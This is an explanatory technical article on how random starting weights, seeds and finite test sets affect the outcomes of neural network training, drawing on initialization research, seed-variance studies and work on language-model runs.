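# How much neural network training depends on the random starting weights, and whether domain knowledge reduces that dependence

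## Starting weights, random seeds and how their effect is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure changes them step by step until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Because the starting values are random, two people who run the same program on the same data can end up with different models. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and about whether building in knowledge of the task makes it matter less.

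Training needs a score to improve. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering it. For each weight, the program calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

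The learning rate sets the length of each step, and the program takes thousands or millions of steps. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the gradient for any one weight depends on the current values of all the others. Different starting weights can therefore send every weight along a different path.

### Why the starting weights must differ

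It would be simpler to start every weight at the same value. A network with two hidden units shows why this fails. A hidden unit sits between input and output, takes a weighted sum of what comes in, and passes it through a simple function. Here the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the task is to learn the absolute value of x from two examples: the answer is 1 when x = 1, and also 1 when x = −1. The network is

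output = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

and a perfect solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, so that one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Let the loss be half the squared error, added up over the two examples, and let the learning rate be 0.1.

If both weights start at 0.2, the output for x = 1 is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low, and the gradient for each weight is −0.6. Both weights move to 0.26. For x = −1, both units output zero, and a small change in either weight leaves them at zero, so this example contributes no gradient. Equal weights get equal gradients, so the two weights stay equal throughout training and gradually rise to 0.5. The network then gets x = 1 exactly right but still outputs 0 for x = −1, because both units compute the same function.

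If the weights start at 0.2 and −0.3, each unit responds to a different example. The weights move to 0.28 and −0.37, then continue to 1 and −1.

Larger networks have the same problem. The textbook section *Numerical Stability and Initialization* tests a layer of 16 hidden units. The largest difference between the gradients of any two units was 0.00 with constant starting weights and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random ones, depending on which of four software libraries ran the code.

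Units must start with different weights, and random numbers are an easy way to ensure this. The textbook's conclusion that starting weights must be random is therefore slightly too strong. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025) proposes filling the layers with sine patterns from a fixed formula, without any random draw. The starting weights then cannot contribute to differences between runs. The same would be true if everyone reused one random draw, but using the same starting weights every time doesn't show whether they are good.

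### The scheme and the draw

An initialisation scheme is the rule for choosing the starting weights, usually a probability distribution. A draw is one particular set of values. Suppose the scheme for the two-unit network picks each weight uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The draw (0.2, −0.3) leads to a perfect model, but (0.2, 0.3) does not, even though its units differ, because neither unit responds to x = −1. Neither therefore receives any gradient from that input, and the weights end at 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The two weights share a sign in half of all draws, so this scheme produces perfect models half the time and useless ones the other half. This small example exaggerates the effect of the draw. With ten hidden units, only one draw in 512 would give all ten the same sign, and practical networks have far more units.

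Much of the classic work on initialisation concerns the scheme, particularly its scale, because the effect of scale compounds across layers. A unit with n inputs adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of the sum is n × Var(w) × the mean square of the inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the strength of the signal by n × Var(w), and L layers multiply it by (n × Var(w))ᴸ. In layers of 256 ReLU units with weights of standard deviation 0.01, the factor per layer is 0.0128, because ReLU halves it, and the mean square of the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over nine layers. With a standard deviation of 1, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

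Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, set out to explain why gradient descent from random starting weights did so poorly in deep networks. Signals travelling forward keep their strength if n_in × Var(w) = 1, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer. Gradients travelling backward keep theirs if n_out × Var(w) = 1, where n_out is the number of outputs. Both conditions hold only when the two numbers are equal, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

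Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Their derivation treats the units as roughly linear. ReLU units are not, since they throw away the negative half of the signal, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, made up for the loss by doubling the variance that the forward condition requires:

Var(w) = 2 / n_in

The choice of rule for setting the starting weights can determine whether a network trains at all. He and colleagues trained a 30-layer network with their rule, but the same network stalled completely with Glorot's. Both rules worked at 22 layers, and on a 14-layer network the final error rates were 33.82% and 33.90%. The textbook's demonstration, a ten-hidden-layer network that classifies pictures of clothing, showed a similar pattern. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing. Across the four software libraries, Glorot's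 rule gave 81% to 85% and He's gave 85% to 87%, so the average advantage of He's rule was smaller than the range among the four runs of Glorot's.

A bad initialization scheme can stop a network from training, while two reasonable schemes may perform almost equally well. Stein and Raidl also argue that the scheme matters more than the exact values drawn from it. They may be right, but the experiments they cite only compare schemes. Measuring the effect of the values themselves requires fixing a sensible scheme and drawing from it many times.

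### What else varies between runs

Repeating a run with new starting weights usually changes other random parts of training too. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists most of them. Programs shuffle the training examples and feed them to the network in small batches. Many also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images, which is called data augmentation. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step. Some models need more randomness. For example, the image generators studied in *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) add fresh random noise inside the loss at every training step.

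Hardware also makes results vary. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors split a sum into many parts that run in parallel and finish in no fixed order. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. No seed controls this variation, and in the library they tested, a programmer could only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

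The data split determines which examples the network learns from and which ones test it, so a new split changes the problem as well as the run. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed starting weights, a fixed batch order and deterministic arithmetic to produce a bit-for-bit identical model every time. The paper still treats variation from the split as something engineering cannot remove.

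A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. It starts a generator that produces a repeatable sequence of numbers, and in many programs every random operation takes the next few numbers from that sequence. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) explains that setting the starting weights, shuffling the data, flipping images and applying dropout all advance the generator, so each changes the numbers that later operations receive. Adding a few units to a layer, for example, uses up more numbers during setup, which can change the data order even when the seed is the same. To address this, the paper resets the generator at the start of every pass through the data.

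Some programs deliberately use one seed for several sources of randomness. The fine-tuning software documented in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) uses one seed for the data split, shuffling, batch order and dropout. Two runs with different seeds therefore differ in all four at once. Two runs with the same seed may still differ slightly, because the software doesn't make the processor's arithmetic deterministic.

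A seed can also control less than its user expects. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) added a trainable block to an existing model that answers questions about images, and trained it with seeds 1, 2 and 3. The seed set the starting weights and dropout, but a configuration error kept it from reaching the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order. On one benchmark the scores were 0.3861, 0.3814 and 0.3908, and the main results table gives a standard deviation of 0.005. Liu and Wu explain in an appendix that this figure is a lower bound on the full variation between runs. The error does help isolate the effect of the starting weights, because it keeps the data order fixed.

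Researchers can separate the sources of variation deliberately by giving each its own seed. For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, varying that source's seed and holding the others constant. Dufour and colleagues did much the same for image generators and added a control group with every seed fixed, in which only the arithmetic could vary. The separate contributions they measured come to 0.50 points on their quality score when combined as if they were independent, but varying everything together gave 0.44. This makes it risky to attribute an exact share of the variation to starting weights.

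### Measuring the difference

The most common measure is the run-to-run spread, which is the standard deviation of a result, such as accuracy, over repeated runs. Estimating it reliably takes more runs than people usually do. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from three runs is uncertain by nearly half its value, and one from 100 runs by about 7%.

Some papers instead report the gap between the best and worst run. This gap is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs, so gaps from different numbers of runs are not comparable. For normally distributed results, the gap averages about 2.3 standard deviations over five runs and 3.9 over 25.

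Both measures mislead when a few runs collapse. If nine runs reach 90% accuracy and one gets stuck at 10%, the standard deviation is 25 points, even though nine of the ten runs agree. A failure rate, the share of runs that end below a stated standard, describes these results better. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats one of these runs, in which learning failed, separately from ordinary variation between seeds. Failure rates are hard to estimate from a few runs, however, because even ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%.

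Churn is the share of inputs on which two trained models give different answers. Unlike the measures above, it compares individual predictions. The example below uses five invented runs on a test of ten yes-or-no questions.

| Run | Questions answered wrongly | Accuracy | Churn against run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 80% | – |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 80% | 40% |
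| 5 | 2, 3 | 80% | 20% |

The standard deviation of accuracy and the gap are both zero, yet the average churn over all ten pairs of runs is 34%. If the questions were loan applications, seven of the ten applicants would get an answer that depended on the random draw. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 40% here. Churn can also be useful, since a majority vote of these five runs answers every question correctly. Such a combination is called an ensemble, and it works only because the runs err on different questions.

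A low value on any of the spread measures does not mean the runs are good. Five runs that all score 60% and make identical mistakes have no spread and no churn, but they are worse than every run in the table.

### Where knowledge can enter

People who train networks often know something about the task beforehand, and they can build that knowledge into the starting weights, the architecture, the loss or the data. Suppose someone training the two-unit network knows that x and −x must always give the same answer. If they draw one starting weight positive and the other negative, the failure rate drops from one half to zero. Building the knowledge into the architecture, the fixed plan of the network, by forcing w₂ to equal −w₁ has the same effect. They can also add a penalty to the loss whenever the outputs for 1 and −1 differ; physics-informed networks use a known equation in this way. In the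 two-unit network, the penalty fixes none of the failed runs and makes them worse at x = 1, because training can reduce the penalty only by lowering that output. Adding mirrored pairs such as 2 and −2 to the data does not help the failed runs either, because neither of their units responds to any input on the missing side.

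## The view that the random draw decides much of a model's quality

Half of all draws ruined the two-unit network, and its user could do little except draw again. On one view, networks in general share this weakness to some degree. How well the finished model works depends in good part on the draw, so a result from a single run partly reflects luck. The clearest evidence for this view comes from very small networks.

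### Early experiments on tiny networks

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating the gradient for every weight in a network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who popularised it in 1986, reported that their networks rarely got stuck at poor solutions. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, suspected that this depended on where training began. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, nine adjustable numbers in all, to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They drew each starting weight uniformly from a range centred on zero and counted a run as a failure if the network still got any of the four input cases wrong after 50,000 passes through them. Failures were rare when the range was −0.5 to 0.5 or narrower, which was the usual choice. As the range widened from ±2 to ±4, the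 failure rate varied from 5% to 50%.

To study individual starting points rather than the scheme for drawing them, Kolen and Pollack fixed seven of the nine weights, varied the other two across a grid of 200 by 200 values, and trained the network from each of the 40,000 points. Nothing else changed, so every difference in the outcome came from the starting weights. They repeated this for an easier task, the "or" function, and grouped the resulting networks by the signs of their weights. When they magnified one region until neighbouring starting points differed by only 0.000016, the networks still fell into different groups, although many had not finished learning when training stopped.

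A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at the same solution. Kolen and Pollack thought the boundaries between basins were so intricate partly because there were so many solutions. Swapping the two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Kolen and Pollack accepted that two nearly identical starts can therefore lie in different basins and still lead to equally good models. They said this sensitivity meant "nothing at all" for engineers, who need only one working set of weights and can copy it, but they thought it mattered to scientists, who could not replicate a result without knowing the starting weights. They also suggested that domain knowledge might help by removing some of the symmetries that multiply the number of solutions.

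### Lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed a reason why some starting weights might be better than others. Their lottery ticket hypothesis states that a dense network, one with all its connections in place, contains a smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same random starting weights, in at most the same number of training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the full network, removed the connections with weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. When they instead gave the remaining connections new random weights, the subnetwork did much worse.

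Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, only small networks should depend on a lucky draw. The number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of connections, so almost every draw of a large enough network should contain a winning ticket, even if winning tickets are rare.

Later work also weakened the claim about the exact starting values. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, resetting the weights to their original values did not reliably work. Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues found in 2020 that resetting them to values from early in training gave better results. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason why a winning set of connections fails with a new draw. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the unit that takes on a certain role may be in a different position after each draw. When they rearranged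 the selected connections to match the new draw, accuracy rose significantly. The connections can therefore be useful with other starting weights if they go to the right units.

### Small networks learning the Game of Life

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, studied the same idea using the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon set the weights of a 25-weight network by hand so that it computed one step perfectly. But when they trained 64 networks of this size from random starting weights, only three (4.7%) learned the rule.

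An unlucky sample of data can't explain these failures. The program generated new boards throughout, so a network almost never saw the same one twice. A network succeeded only if it reached perfect accuracy. Networks of the same size also trained in parallel on the same boards, so the main difference between them was their starting weights.

Networks with three times as many filters, the small pattern detectors that make up each layer, succeeded more than half the time. The small network has two filters in its first layer and one in its second, while the tripled network has six and three, so there are 45 ways to pick a small network out of the larger one. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.953⁴⁵ = 89% of runs, compared with 1 − 0.953³ = 13% for three separate copies of the small network. The 45 chances aren't really independent, because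 the small networks share filters, but the calculation shows how tripling the size could help so much. Extra size helped less on harder versions of the task. When the network had to predict three or more steps ahead, fewer than half the runs succeeded even at 24 times the minimal size.

Springer and Kenyon also took one successful set of starting weights and altered it. Flipping the sign of a single randomly chosen weight made training fail about 20% of the time, and four to six flips brought the success rate below 50%. But the successful set with several signs flipped still did much better than a new random set, so good starting weights seem to have other good ones near them. Training on boards with a particular share of live cells also greatly increased the chance of success.

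### Ten thousand seeds on one task

Measuring small differences in accuracy between seeds takes many runs. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard notes that the field would usually treat a gap of that size, 1.82 points, as a real improvement.

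Longer training did not remove the variation. Picard trained 500 networks for twice as long, until accuracy had stopped rising, and the standard deviation was still 0.20 points. He also trained three models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the gap between the best and worst seeds was just under 0.5. These runs probably understate the variation, because all runs of a model started from the same previously trained weights, except in the last layer.

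The gaps look less surprising once the number of seeds is taken into account. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the best and worst of n runs is

expected gap = 2σ × ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here z is the distance above the average in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of runs that fall below z. The term n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ describes how likely it is that the best of the n runs lands at z, with all the others below it. The integral is therefore the average position of the best run, and it is doubled because the worst run lies, on average, equally far below the average. The expected gap between the best and worst runs is about 4.5 standard deviations for 50 runs, 6.1 for 500 and 7.7 for 10,000.

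| Picard's experiment | Seeds | Standard deviation | Gap expected from a bell curve | Gap observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.77 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 0.20 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining | 50 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

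The extreme seeds are about as extreme as a bell curve predicts, although Picard calls them "black swans". Much of the difference between the CIFAR-10 gap and the ImageNet gaps comes from the different numbers of seeds tested. The CIFAR-10 gap is about four times as large, but the standard deviation is only a little more than twice as large.

Picard also infers that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread in scores stayed the same after accuracy levelled off. This doesn't follow, because a seed that did well in these runs might not do well with another network or dataset. The stable spread shows only that the runs didn't converge on one score.

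Ordinary variation can still mislead people. With a standard deviation of 0.23, two runs of the same program will differ by at least half a point about 12% of the time. Reporting the best of ten seeds will overstate the typical result by 0.35 points on average. Picard worries that the whole field does this unintentionally, because researchers adjust and rerun their programs many times and conferences tend to select the highest scores.

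His figures measure the combined effect of everything the seed controlled, including the order of the data, so the share due to starting weights could be much smaller. Some of the spread may also come from the limited number of test images rather than from real differences in quality.

### Failed runs and ordinary variation

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six image classifiers 16 times per setting and found both failed runs and ordinary variation. The most extreme differences were in LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its best run reached 99.0% accuracy, but four of the 16 runs barely learned anything, ending at 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%, where guessing would give about 10%. That is a failure rate of 25%, although with only 16 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

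Pham and colleagues then fixed all the seeds, so every run had the same starting weights, nominal data order, dropout and data augmentation. Runs could differ only in how the software and hardware carried out the training. The table gives the largest gap they found for each network across 11 combinations of software versions, so a typical gap would be smaller.

| Network | Weights | Gap with random seeds (points) | Gap with fixed seeds (points) |
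|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds removed nearly all the variation in the three small networks but made no clear difference in the three larger ones, where two of the gaps were slightly wider. A statistical test confirmed a change in the spread only for LeNet5. The results for the larger networks count against the view that starting weights decide much of a model's quality, because these networks varied just as much when every run began from the same weights.

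Pham and colleagues attribute LeNet5's failures to the random starting weights. This is plausible, but their experiment does not establish it, because fixing the seeds also fixed the other random choices. No runs failed with fixed seeds, but this does not mean that fixing them improves training, since a bad seed might have made all 16 runs fail.

Failed training runs are easier to notice than ordinary variation. A user who sees 10% accuracy on handwritten digits knows that something is wrong and can train again, losing mainly time. But if a network ends half a point below average, the user can discover this only through repeated runs. Of 225 papers that Pham and colleagues checked, only about 19.5% used repeated runs to measure variation.

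### Language models

Training language models repeatedly is expensive, so the 50 runs in *PolyPythias* are especially useful. The models have between 14 million and 410 million weights, small by current standards. Accuracy at each size was similar across the ten seeds, except for seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, whose scores dropped after the loss spiked during training. Both outliers were at the largest size, whereas in the Game of Life experiments the smallest networks failed most often. Two runs are too few to show that larger language models are less reliable, and the spikes could have come from the data order as easily as from the starting weights.

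Models with similar accuracy still answered some questions differently. The paper measures agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement settled at a κ of around 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% of questions and disagree on the other 37.5%, which is the churn.

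Some individual skills also depended on the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models could continue a sequence that counted up to 9 and then started again. Some of the smaller models learned to, and others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models learned it, though at different points in training. The skill appeared suddenly, when the model's attention heads, which control what earlier text it draws on, learned the right patterns. Copying those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change gave it most of the skill.

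Random variation between training runs can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10% at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see the skill appear in a single jump, although the chance of learning it rose steadily. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains many apparent breakthroughs. They found that on some tasks, models trained from different seeds split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not.

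### Starting weights or data order?

Kolen and Pollack's grids and the Game of Life experiments show that starting weights alone can decide whether training succeeds, but they show this only for tiny networks. The larger studies usually changed several things at once. For example, Baherwani and colleagues attribute their results to "initialization", but their ten seeds also changed the data order. Earlier research on fine-tuning, summarised in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), found that the starting weights and the data order both contribute.

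The PolyPythias collection includes additional 160-million-weight models meant to separate the effects of data order and starting weights. Three differ only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models differ only in starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used them to compare which kinds of text mattered most at each stage of training. The pattern hardly differed among the weight-seed models and varied slightly more among the data-order models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used the same collection to study a stage of training at which models do worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. At the lowest point, accuracy ranged from 27.3% to 35.7% among the weight-seed models and from 19.3% to 36.3% among the data-order models.

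Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that the weight-seed models had not been trained from different starting weights. Each file of starting weights was different, as intended, but by the first training step the original model's weights had replaced them, and only a trace of the discarded weights remained in the optimiser's record of past gradients. The weight-seed models therefore provide almost no evidence about how much starting weights matter, even though both comparisons seem to show that they matter less than data order. The finding of a below-chance stage in *Copying Before Suppression* doesn't depend on the faulty models, because the stage also appeared in models with ordinary seeds, at least two of which did start from different weights.

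Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different starting weights but the same data order as the original model, and a fresh copy of the original for comparison. They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They trained a "teacher" to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers. They then checked how often the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

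| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing the data order, which suggests that starting weights still affect a model at the end of training. But the result depended on the method. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the preference passed from teacher to student in all kinds of pairs, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

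A lasting effect of the starting weights does not in itself make a model better or worse. The experiment measures how easily a preference passes from one model to another, and two models could pass preferences poorly between them yet be equally good at everything else. Measuring the effect on quality would require training many language models from different starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Two new models are too few to estimate how much quality varies between runs.

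## The view that most of the spread comes from finite test sets

Picard's best and worst seeds were 1.82 points apart, but every network was tested on the same 10,000 images, and some may have been lucky on those images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Keller Jordan argues that this kind of luck accounts for nearly all the variation between standard runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that the networks would do almost equally well on a very large number of new images of the same kind. Below, "true accuracy" means a network's accuracy on all such images, not just those in the test set.

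### Lucky seeds on new images

Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Each run made 64 passes through the training data. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst.

He then split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and found that runs that did well on one half had almost no tendency to do well on the other. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. If scores follow a bell curve, those runs were about 0.26 points above average on the first half, so less than a tenth of their lead remained on the second.

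This result depends on long training. Jordan also trained 60,000 networks for only four passes through the training data. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and runs that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other, so some of these networks really were better than others.

### Independent errors

Equally good networks can get different scores because each gets a slightly different set of examples right. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get example i right. In any one run, the result on that example is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Jordan's independent-errors assumption is that a run that gets one example wrong is no more likely than other runs to get another one wrong. The variances then add up, and for a test set of N examples

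Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Examples that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variance. Suppose that each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 images right in a test set of 10,000, and that the results on the other 9,000 never change. The per-image variances sum to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the variance of the accuracy is 250/10,000² = 0.0000025 and the standard deviation is 0.16 points. A test set of 100 images with the same mix has ten uncertain images. The variance is then 2.5/100² = 0.00025, and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, ten times larger for the same networks.

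Jordan estimated pᵢ for every test image and put the values into the formula. For the long runs, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For the four-pass runs, it predicted 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56.

He also looked at pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five were more than two percentage points away from the prediction. However, this check could miss small correlations that add up across the test set. If every pair were right together 0.01 percentage points more often than independence predicts, true accuracy would have a standard deviation of a full point. The close match between predicted and observed spread is better evidence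 because it rules out such widespread small correlations.

Any spread beyond the prediction is a sign that errors move together, as they would if some networks were better in general. Jordan proves that this excess gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

Var(true accuracy) ≈ N/(N − 1) × (observed variance − predicted variance)

With the rounded figures above, √(0.149² − 0.145²) is about 0.034 points. Jordan's own estimate is 0.033, and he found 0.034 for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. With a spread this small, someone who could identify the truly best of ten seeds would gain only about 0.05 points. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) applied the same estimate to a much faster training program, with 10,000 runs at each of several settings. In every setting, the variance in true accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

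A test score can be imprecise even when it barely changes between seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers to fixed questions from the noise in the choice of questions. Changing the seed and testing on the same questions measures only the first. Suppose two models never change their answers between runs, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. A different 100 questions could easily reverse their order. Similarly, Jordan's figures imply that his average of 94.42% is uncertain by about 0.18 points as an estimate of true accuracy, even after 60,000 runs, because every run was tested on the same 10,000 images.

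### Why calibrated runs must vary

Jordan also offers a proof that some variation in test scores is unavoidable. It starts from calibration, a property that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found in repeated runs of image classifiers. In a task with two classes, A and B, q is the share of runs that answer A for a given input. The runs are calibrated if, among all inputs with the same q, a share q belong to A. For example, of all the pictures that exactly 30% of the networks call a cat, 30% would be cats.

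The proof first works out the error rate. Among inputs with a given q, a share q belong to A, and a run gets each of these wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, belong to B, and a run gets each of these wrong with probability q. The error rate in this group is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance on a single input is q(1 − q), because a run is right with probability q or 1 − q, depending on which class is correct. This is half the error rate. Averaged over all inputs, the single-input variance is E/2, where E is the overall error rate.

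The last step moves from single inputs to a test set of N examples drawn independently from the same source. The variance of an average has one part from the individual examples and another from the tendency of pairs of examples to go right or wrong together. The first part is E/2 divided by N. Jordan shows that the average link between pairs equals V, the variance in true accuracy between runs. Averaged over possible test sets, the result is

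Var(accuracy) = E/(2N) + (1 − 1/N) × V

V cannot be negative, so the variance of the test scores must be at least E/(2N), which is above zero if the networks make any errors. In the coin-flip example, if every run gets the other 9,000 images right, the error rate is 5%, and E/(2N) is 0.05/20,000, which is again 0.0000025.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. He set V to zero and predicted the spread from only the error rate and the number of test images. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks.

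The proof does not limit V, however, so calibrated runs could also differ greatly in true accuracy. Only the experiments show that they usually don't. With more than two classes, the proof gives a weaker minimum for the variance, E/(kN) for k classes. For CIFAR-10, this means a standard deviation of at least 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, the guaranteed minimum is below 0.01 points, compared with an observed 0.118.

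*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* calls the variation "unavoidable", but this holds only for calibrated runs. Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear model on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01 points because training always ended at the same solution. Those runs made the same mistakes every time, so they were not calibrated.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* reports that averaging a network's predictions over altered copies of each test image reduced the spread in test scores but made calibration worse.

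Calibration is also only approximate in practice. If it were exact, churn would equal the error rate, since two runs disagree on an input with probability 2q(1 − q). Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing only the starting weights. The average error rate was 33.7% and the churn was 30.7%. By their measure, calibration error was 0.098, about twice the 0.044 they found when the networks also learned from different images. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) found that calibration got worse on inputs where networks disagreed more, and much worse on images from a different source. They also point out that calibration can't be assumed on new data, because checking it requires the correct answers for that data.

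### When errors move together

The independent-errors assumption fails if one difference between two networks changes many answers at once. For example, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, each with a different seed that controlled both the data order and the starting values of the newly added weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring model did much worse on logic questions, and it failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

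Kirouane and Petrocheilos explain the swings on logic questions as a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model identified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it now tended to answer "unknown". This tendency affects hundreds of questions together, so a larger test set would not average it away. Three seeds are too few to show how often such drops happen.

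Jordan found a similar exception in BERT, an older language model. He fine-tuned each of its two standard sizes 1,000 times on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table compares these runs with his image classifiers. The last column is the estimated variance in true accuracy divided by the variance in test-set accuracy.

| Training | Spread on test set (points) | Spread in true accuracy (points) | Real share of variance |
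|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT, smaller model | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT, larger model | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

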